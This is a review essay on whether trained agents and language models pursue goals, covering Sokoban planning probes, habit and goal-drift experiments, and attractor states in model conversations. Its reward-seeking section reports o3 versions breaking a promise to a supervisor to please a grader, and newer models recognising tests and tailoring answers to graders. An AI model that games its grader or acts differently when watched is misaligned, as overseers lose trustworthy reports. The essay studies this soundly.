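Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays Sokoban well. It has a memory laid out like the board, and it runs through its layers several times before each move. Its designers gave it no planner and no model of what moves do.

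Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether such a network had learned to plan. For each square of the board, each layer of its memory holds 32 numbers, *g*. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers how the network would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. The probe computes a score for each answer *k* from a set of weights *w_k* and picks the highest:

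score_k = w_k · g

A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the initial route ran into an obstacle.

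A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. Adding *w_k* to *g* is bound to raise the probe's score for *k*, because:

w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + |w_k|²

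The network's behaviour usually changed to match the edits. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% after edits with random weights. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for edits with random weights.

The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate over these rounds. During training, the network's ability to solve extra levels after such a pause developed alongside its plans. A fixed set of responses to the board would not benefit from the extra time. The benefit is modest, however. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7% improvement when a DRC network processes the opening position ten times.

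Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plans without a probe. Of the 96 channels in their network's memory, 59 store planned moves. For example, a strong signal on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network is going to push a box right from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network builds a plan as follows:

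1. Signals appear next to the boxes and targets.
2. Each round of computation extends them by about a square, straight ahead if possible and round a corner if not.
3. Walls produce negative signals, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes compete, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers turned the negative signals at a wall into positive ones, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

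This is much closer to goal-directed action than anything found in CoinRun. The network represents where pushes will take a box and uses these predictions to guide its moves, which roughly meets the belief criterion. The desire criterion remains untested, because the targets stayed attractive throughout. Taufeeque and colleagues still consider the network a proven case of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

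The network's goal differs slightly from the one that the reward describes. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, and it normally takes short routes. It apparently favours them because it usually finishes building them first, rather than because it aims to save steps. To test this, the researchers started it off with two unfinished routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares instead, it chose the short one.

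Other failures occur because the network learned on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its signals fade before a route is complete. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 strengthened the signals without giving the network a new goal, and let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. The original network had failed on any above 15 by 15.

### Do newer networks plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more DRC networks that they had trained separately. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it planned. They withheld the paper by Bush and colleagues and blocked web access. On average the agents recovered 8.33 of that paper's 11 findings. They did better at reading the network's planned moves than at editing them,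 and they missed its search from both ends. The confirmation is weaker because Chung worked on both studies and the original paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language models.

A memory laid out like the board and repeated computation probably make planning easier to learn. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) trained new Sokoban networks with and without a memory that carries over between moves. The networks with this memory did better in every setting and reached their best results with only two to four layers. We would expect this if they continued a plan from one move to the next, though scores alone can't show that they did. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network with a more ordinary design, but leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

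Editing internal predictions has also worked outside games. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied the method to networks that plan a car's route. Changing a network's internal predictions about other vehicles often changed the planned route, and correcting wrong predictions often restored a suitable one. A network trained to copy recorded driving responded less reliably to edits that called for speeding up.

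In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) altered single features of scenes in the game Crafter and watched how a network's estimate of future reward changed. They conclude that the estimate contains a model of the game's world. But in CoinRun, the estimate and the moves didn't match at the end wall, so a sensible estimate doesn't show that the policy uses the same knowledge.

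Planning may also be uncommon in game-playing networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, focusing on simplified versions of the tasks they had learned. Every agent did much worse overall. An agent that pursues a goal and understands the game should do better when the game is made simpler. However, some of the failures may have occurred because the simplified games looked unfamiliar.

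### Switching the goal after training

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated an agent that can take something like the devaluation test, because it receives its current goal as an image. It moves through a T-shaped maze with an exit at each end of the crossbar. One part of the agent, the habitual part, proposes what to do from what it sees and remembers. The goal-directed part also takes the goal image and searches for a proposal that it predicts will lead to a matching view. The agent then averages the two proposals, *z*, giving more weight to the less variable one:

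z = (w_h z_h + w_g z_g) / (w_h + w_g), where w = 1/σ²

The subscripts stand for habit and goal, and σ is the standard deviation of a proposal, which measures how uncertain it is. If both proposals have a σ of 1, each gets half the weight. If practice reduces the habit's σ to 0.5 and the goal's stays at 1, the habit's *w* rises to 4, and it gets four-fifths of the weight.

Han and colleagues trained simulated agents for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, with 50 agents for each amount of training. The agents learned that the left exit gave the larger reward. The researchers then made the left exit worthless, replaced the goal image with a view of the right exit, and looked at the next two trials. The agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted significantly towards the right exit. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 shifted much less, and the habit had more weight in their decisions.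 Some agents set off to the left and then turned back.

The result resembles the classic finding in rats, but Han and colleagues designed the agent with a habitual part, a goal-directed part and a rule for combining them. Training made the habit's uncertainty fall faster than the goal's. The simulation therefore shows that growing confidence in a practised response could turn goal-directed behaviour into habit, but not that reward training creates two such systems in a network that starts without them. It also varied only the amount of practice, which in rats is neither necessary nor sufficient for a habit.

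Agents with more training took longer to adapt to the new rewards, yet while adapting they relied less on habit than agents with less training did. Their goal-directed part had itself become slow to adjust, possibly because training pushes the goal-directed and habitual parts to agree. An experimenter who saw only the slow change in behaviour would probably have attributed it entirely to habit.

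## Language-model agents given a goal

Han and colleagues could change their simulated agent's goal by swapping one image for another. Researchers can change a language model's goal with a sentence, which should make it easier to find out whether the model is pursuing that goal. But unlike rats, language models have learned from text about goals, habits and the experiments that test for them.

### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

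A language model starts out as a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue a text but has no particular tendency to do what someone asks. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Developers then train the model further. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish two methods. Developers can train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as requests followed by helpful answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, as with the game-playing networks, by scoring the model's own outputs. The score can depend on the outcome of a whole series of actions in a software environment.

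To make an agent, a developer puts a language model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model can currently use. The model then reads the context and writes its next action.

A goal can be in a language-model agent's context or in its weights. An instruction such as "reach the goal square" is in the context and is gone when a new conversation starts. A tendency learned in training is in the weights, so it persists across conversations. An agent can have a clear goal in its context and tendencies in its weights that lead it to do something else.

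### Skill that goes unused

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's result with the best result its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here *R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R** is the result the agent would get if it used its abilities in full. A score of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

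In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of typically about 10%. For a block of 8 cm, that is 0.8 cm. Averaging nine readings cuts the typical error to about 0.27 cm, so an agent that wants the tallest tower should measure repeatedly. The researchers estimated *R** as follows:

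1. They gave the model the sole task of finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors.
2. In a simulation, they added errors of this size to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task.
3. They picked the two blocks that then looked tallest and noted how tall the tower really was.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the average.

Suppose a random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulation gives an *R** of 18 cm, and the agent's towers average 17 cm. The agent's score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring might have an *R** of only 16 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first agent's.

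In other tasks, the agent had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by naming the blocks for each tower or by stacking them. In the stacking version, a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time, and a distracting Wikipedia passage sometimes appeared.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. The shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to report a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several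 measurements, but did not take them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

Models often get worse as their context grows, which could explain the result without any lack of effort. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so context length did not fully explain the result. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built taller towers when urged to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it still did much worse than its measuring skill allowed.

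Calling the shortfall a lack of will may still be too simple. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short. Each extra measurement would then have a drawback, and a model that stopped early would resemble the chess player for whom further search is not worth the effort. The score measures how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt, but not whether another goal or a habit of brevity limited that pursuit.

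The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before answering. Those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores therefore come from a generation of models that developers have since replaced.

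### Finding a way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a map of a square grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The map showed the whole grid, so the model didn't need to explore or remember anything.

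The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two points. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the agent ten times on each. They counted a move as optimal if it lay on a shortest route to the goal. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The agent's moves also varied more from run to run on harder grids, so its errors were partly random.

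Worse results on harder grids are evidence about the agent's ability but little evidence about its goal, so Arghal and colleagues also changed the grids in ways that kept them equally hard. They mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so GPT-OSS-20B seems to have headed for the goal square wherever it was. In contrast, the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied tended to go towards the top-right corner, and it should do much worse if someone rotated its mazes so that the cheese was usually at the bottom left.

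### The useless key

The researchers then added a key to each grid. In some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch the key first. Others had no door, so the key was useless. A third kind had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared these with identical grids without a key.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Optimal moves | Runs in which the agent took the key |
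|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

With a locked door, the agent handled the extra step almost perfectly, as we would expect if it fetched the key to reach the goal. But it also picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

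The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, so detours towards the key made up roughly 2% of all moves. A wrong move unrelated to the key would also bring the agent closer to it perhaps half the time. The grids with two routes are useful here because the agent could collect the key without a detour. If the key had no effect on the agent's route and the agent had no preference for one side, it should have collected the key in about half the runs, but it did so in two-thirds.

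Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always suppress this association. If so, the detour resembles a habit, since the sight of a key triggers an approach that serves no purpose in the task. However, a rat's habit develops from its own rewarded presses, while the model may have picked up its association from text about other players.

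The agent may instead have acted on a false belief. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the agent may have assumed it would need the key, like the students who kept pressing because they thought pressing earned coins. Or it may have had a second goal of collecting keys, as the network that hoarded keys for chests seemed to. Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

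| Change to the experiment | If a habit draws the agent to the key | If the agent wrongly thinks it needs the key | If the agent also wants keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says that the key opens nothing | It still approaches the key | It ignores the key | It still approaches the key |
| A wall blocks the direct path to the key | It gives up on the key | It goes round the wall | It goes round the wall |

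The researchers could also vary how much the model reasons. People fell back on practised responses when they had too little time to prepare. If the model's reasoning normally overrides a habitual tendency to pick up the key, limiting that reasoning should make it do so more often. To test whether the tendency comes from text about games, the researchers could give the key an unfamiliar name without changing its function.

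### A blurred map and a short plan

An agent that takes a wrong turn may still be pursuing its goal if it has misread the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal signals, as Bush and colleagues had done with the Sokoban network, to find out how the model represented the grid. Each probe received the signals and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

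On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe got only 39.1% of squares right, while a small neural network got 75.7% right. The decoded maps were blurred, usually marking the goal's true square as the goal but often marking its neighbours as well. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the agent's or the goal's position was on average less than two steps off.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

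This is plausible, but the figures don't fully establish it. The agent's moves matched the real grid about 87% of the time on average across the grid sizes, more often than they matched the decoded map. If a map puts the goal one row too high, a mistaken step upwards can count as correct by luck. A comparison with randomly blurred maps would show how many errors the decoded maps explain.

Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from signals recorded before the model began to reason, and 66.5% of the time from signals recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted the next five moves in a row correctly only 7.3% of the time from the earlier signals, and less often from the later ones. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. However, a probe that knew only the rough direction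 of the goal would also beat random guessing, because agents often take several steps in the same direction.

When Arghal and colleagues replaced the signals they had decoded with signals from another grid, one layer at a time, the agent's choices did not change. They could change its choices only by replacing signals in every layer at once, either at the words of the map or just before the answer. The map and the plan can be decoded from the model, but nobody has shown that the model uses them to make its choices. The evidence for a plan is therefore weaker than in Sokoban, where editing the decoded plan usually changed the route.

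### A devaluation test for language models

None of these experiments made the goal worthless after the agent had learned to reach it. Schulz and Scheuber describe how to do this with a language model:

1. Use rewards to train an agent to give particular responses to particular cues, each of which earns a particular outcome. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time.
2. Make one outcome worthless. The experimenter can either set its reward to zero in a separate phase, without comment, or tell the agent.
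3. Test the agent without feedback, as experimenters test rats without food.
4. Check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.
5. Silence the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, and test the agent again.

The experiment was designed to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. One is that people with compulsions have weak goal-directed control, and the other is that they form habits too strongly.

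| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent keep responding for the worthless outcome? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Well |
| What happens after silencing? | It keeps responding | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

The most serious problem is that the model's training text probably includes accounts of such experiments, in which rats keep pressing a lever for unwanted food after long practice. A model given long training could therefore keep responding because such accounts usually continue that way, without having formed a habit.

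In one study, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious ones after reading a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original study therefore can't distinguish a model in an anxiety-like state from one that continues a familiar kind of text.

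A recommended control for a habit built by training is a "told copy", the same model before the training, with a description of the training in its context. If the told copy, like the trained model, keeps responding for the worthless outcome, reading about the training is enough to produce the behaviour. If it does not, but can use such descriptions in other tasks, the training itself must have added something.

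Silencing part of the model is the best safeguard, because the agent is given the same text before and after, so the text can't explain a difference in behaviour. It is also the hardest step, because researchers may not find a part to silence. Manusky and colleagues knew which part of a mouse's brain to suppress, but a language model may not have separate components for habits and goals, in which case researchers can use only the behavioural tests.

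Making the outcome worthless without telling the model seems more informative than telling it the outcome is worthless, because a model that follows instructions may stop as soon as it is told, whatever tendencies it developed in training.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment yet. Schulz and Scheuber published the design in November 2026 without results. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none had used a told copy. Their earlier experiment suggests that the training stage is practical. They trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair had the same actions and the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs.

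### Drifting away from the goal

Long tasks offer another way to look for something like a habit, because an agent's own earlier actions stay in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers measured how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with that goal than it did when nothing interfered:

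drift = share invested in line with the goal normally − share under test

An agent that normally puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares, but only 60% during the test, has a drift of 0.2.

In one test, agents received emails and news articles that favoured a different goal. Agents with the goal of making a profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 towards cutting emissions, while agents with the opposite goal drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. These agents may have been acting on another goal rather than losing track of the first. A firmer prompt telling them to ignore everything but the assigned goal removed most of the drift.

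Another test resembles the driver's trip to the shops on a day off. The agent first had to pursue profit, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted, even with the firmer prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones, although the prompt had told them to sell the unsuitable shares they held.

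Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so it probably wasn't mainly caused by the instruction being too far back in the context. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as a habit grows under the repetition rule whether or not the action brings a reward. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings has also stopped working properly, which is different from continuing to pursue profit.

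The comparison with habit may not fit GPT-4o mini. The driver still knows that she wanted to go shopping, but when the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for its goal at the end of the hardest test, it usually named one that conflicted with its original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini may have adopted the new goal, or it may have inferred a goal from the record of its trades. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test on newer models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

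### Does reward training create a goal of its own?

An agent may also have a goal that nobody put in its prompt. During reward training, a grader (usually another program) scores the model's outputs. A model could learn to do what the user wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, the two goals lead to the same behavior, as seeking the coin and running right do in CoinRun when the coin is always at the right end of the level.

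Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

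This comes close to testing the belief criterion. The documents change how the model believes an action will be rewarded, and the researchers check whether the action changes too. If finishing the task were a habit, beliefs about the grader should not affect whether the model does it.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from early and late in its reward training, before any safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

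| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding tests to check whether the late version had simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The tests included documents about style choices such as quotation marks. During training, the model sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. The trend varied in size between tests, but it seems specific to graders.

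The method can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The released o3 had safety training, so the results don't show how it behaves. In a related experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the grid experiments, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

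Newer models are harder to test because they may recognise the test. In one example the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. OpenAI reports that similar reasoning increased during reward training in o3 and newer models. These reports show that the reasoning occurs, but not how much it controls what the models do.

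The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment in December 2026 with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reward training. Reward training did not have the same effect on Olmo 3. One negative result does not overturn the finding for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any reward training makes a model seek reward.

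### Why varied training might matter

The difference between models could depend on how varied their training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for working out why a trait becomes more common during reward training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

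A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model completes 1,000 successful training episodes, spread evenly across several environments. In half of them it uses a trick that works only in the current environment, and in the other half it works out what the grader rewards and does that. With 5 environments, training strengthens each trick 100 times and the general strategy 500 times. With 100 environments, it strengthens each trick only 5 times, but the general strategy still 500 times. The general strategy can therefore become dominant even if it starts out much rarer. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model and finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very unlikely at first.

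The example assumes that success in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others. The same reasoning applies to any general strategy, including doing what the user asks. OpenAI has reported that improvements from training models to behave well carry over to areas outside the training. The variety of environments alone therefore doesn't determine which general strategy a model learns. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that follows the grader then gets more reward than one that follows the user.

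This makes reward-seeking harder to correct than the failure in CoinRun. Occasionally moving the coin was enough to reduce that failure, because running right then earned less reward. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward loses no reward when developers add more environments. Researchers could test the prediction directly by giving copies of one model the same amount of reward training in few or many environments, then using the invented documents to see which copies side with the grader.

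## Language models left to run: repeating cycles, stable regions and scattered errors

Language-model agents usually have a task and stop when they finish it. Researchers have also let models run with little or no goal, by repeatedly feeding a model its own output or by leaving two models to talk to each other. The text often settles into a pattern nobody requested, such as a loop of two sentences or a conversation about cosmic unity.

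### Two versions of one sentence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. If *Tₙ* is the text after *n* rounds and *P* is the model's paraphrasing, then:

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

Although even a short sentence can be reworded in a great many ways, the text soon began to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini repeatedly reworded a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh round, the filibuster was a "safeguard" that kept a majority from "dominating" the minority. In the eighth it was a "protection" against "overpowering", and in the ninth "safeguard" and "dominating" were back.

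To measure this, the researchers used edit distance, *d*, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the result from 0 (identical) to 1. They compared each version with the one from two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, so each version differed from the one two rounds earlier by only 0.17 on average. Llama 3 70B had a weaker cycle and scored 0.60. A high score doesn't prove there is a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would score 1, so the researchers also compared every round with every other. Even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered ones, but the two groups differed.

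In each round the model saw only the latest version, so it can't have been trying to bring back the version from two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is reversible, since if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. If each is also the most likely rewording of the other, the text will alternate between them. The researchers encouraged this by generating ten candidates in each round and keeping the most probable one. When they kept less probable candidates, the cycle weakened, but the text strayed further from its original meaning.

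Because the model is told to reword the text each time, it can't settle on one version. In one variation, the researchers showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and asked for a text that differed from both. The cycle then grew from two versions to three, and the model still returned to the old wording as soon as the instructions allowed it.

The test of a limit cycle is a small push, and the researchers tried several kinds on longer texts.

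| Disturbance | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt demanding more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words, also 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words, also 5% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

For comparison, a single paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. The cycle also persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, alternated between four models, or made the choice of words more random.

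This is good evidence of an attractor, but the edits made after every round would make successive versions differ even if the cycle were no weaker. Disturbing the text once and seeing whether the same two versions return would be more informative. Starting from several wordings of the same sentence would show how large the basin of attraction is.

Tasks other than paraphrasing also produced cycles. The scores were similar when models repeatedly polished a text (0.86) or translated it into another language and back (0.87). Rewriting informal text as formal and back again produced a weaker cycle (0.65).

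### Conversations that end in the same place

In 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, which had hardly any instructions beyond being told that they were free to do what they liked. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of this length, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

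Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one proposed explanation, that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 messages (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). This feedback explains why the conversations don't stay at polite greetings, but not where they end up. Something has to stop the growth, and perhaps there is little left to intensify once a message contains only emoji.

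Ko and Geiping looked for end regions in more ordinary conversations. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one side in favour and the other against. The debaters were either two copies of one model or two different models. A program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic, to remove differences that came only from the topic.

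When models debated copies of themselves, all the debates began in roughly the same region, but each model then moved towards its own region, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. The researchers repeated some debates with different random choices, and these ended in similar places.

Their score for how separate the regions are is less convincing. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But a little algebra shows that every model must score above 1. If *W_A* and *W_B* are the spreads of the two sets of replies and *D* is the distance between their centres, then:

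score = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

Two models whose final replies had the same centre and the same spread would score 2, so Nemotron's score of 1.50 is no evidence that it has its own region. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 suggests that it might. The repeated debates are better evidence than the scores.

When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Let *a* be the point where model A ends up with a copy of itself, *b* the same for model B, and *m* the point where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is:

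pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means A ended no closer to B's usual region, and a pull of 1 means it moved the full distance toward it. Claude Haiku was the hardest to move, with an average pull of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest, with 0.67. However, GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairings the researchers list, with GPT-4o mini, so it may be harder to move with other partners. Claude Haiku also tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. The models also moved sideways, by roughly 0.8 times the distance between the two regions, so a debate between two models doesn't simply end somewhere between their usual regions.

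In November 2026, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen checked whether newer models also reach spiritual bliss (*Worldviews in Large Language Models*). They ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models, again between copies of the same model and with an open-ended prompt. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite settled into spiritual bliss within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

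Models from four developers reached this state, so it can't be a quirk of one company's training. The two Claude models also differed from each other. The sample was small, with five conversations per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that settle into bliss, judged which stage each conversation had reached.

### Is the end of the conversation a goal?

There is reasonable evidence that these regions draw in conversations from many starting points, as attractors do. Debates on 20 topics ended in similar regions, and some safety tests drifted into spiritual bliss from unrelated tasks. But most of the safety tests did not drift there, so either they started outside the basin of attraction or 50 turns were too few.

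There is much less evidence that a conversation would return after a disturbance. A researcher could wait until two copies of a model were exchanging spiral emoji, insert a request to check an invoice, and then leave them alone again. If they went back to the emoji, it would be fair to call the region stable. In the mixed debates, the unfamiliar partner disturbs the conversation throughout, so they can't show whether a model would return if left to itself.

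The conversations are also short, and with 20 turns or 60 messages it is hard to tell a stable region from a slow drift that would continue. Each new message depends on the whole conversation so far, which keeps growing, so the full state never repeats. Only the subject and style of the latest messages seem to settle.

Under Flint's definition, two copies of a model that reliably ended in spiritual bliss would count as an optimizing system, as the marble in the bowl does. The belief and desire criteria are harder to meet. The model would have to expect its messages to lead to this state, and write them because it wanted to reach it.

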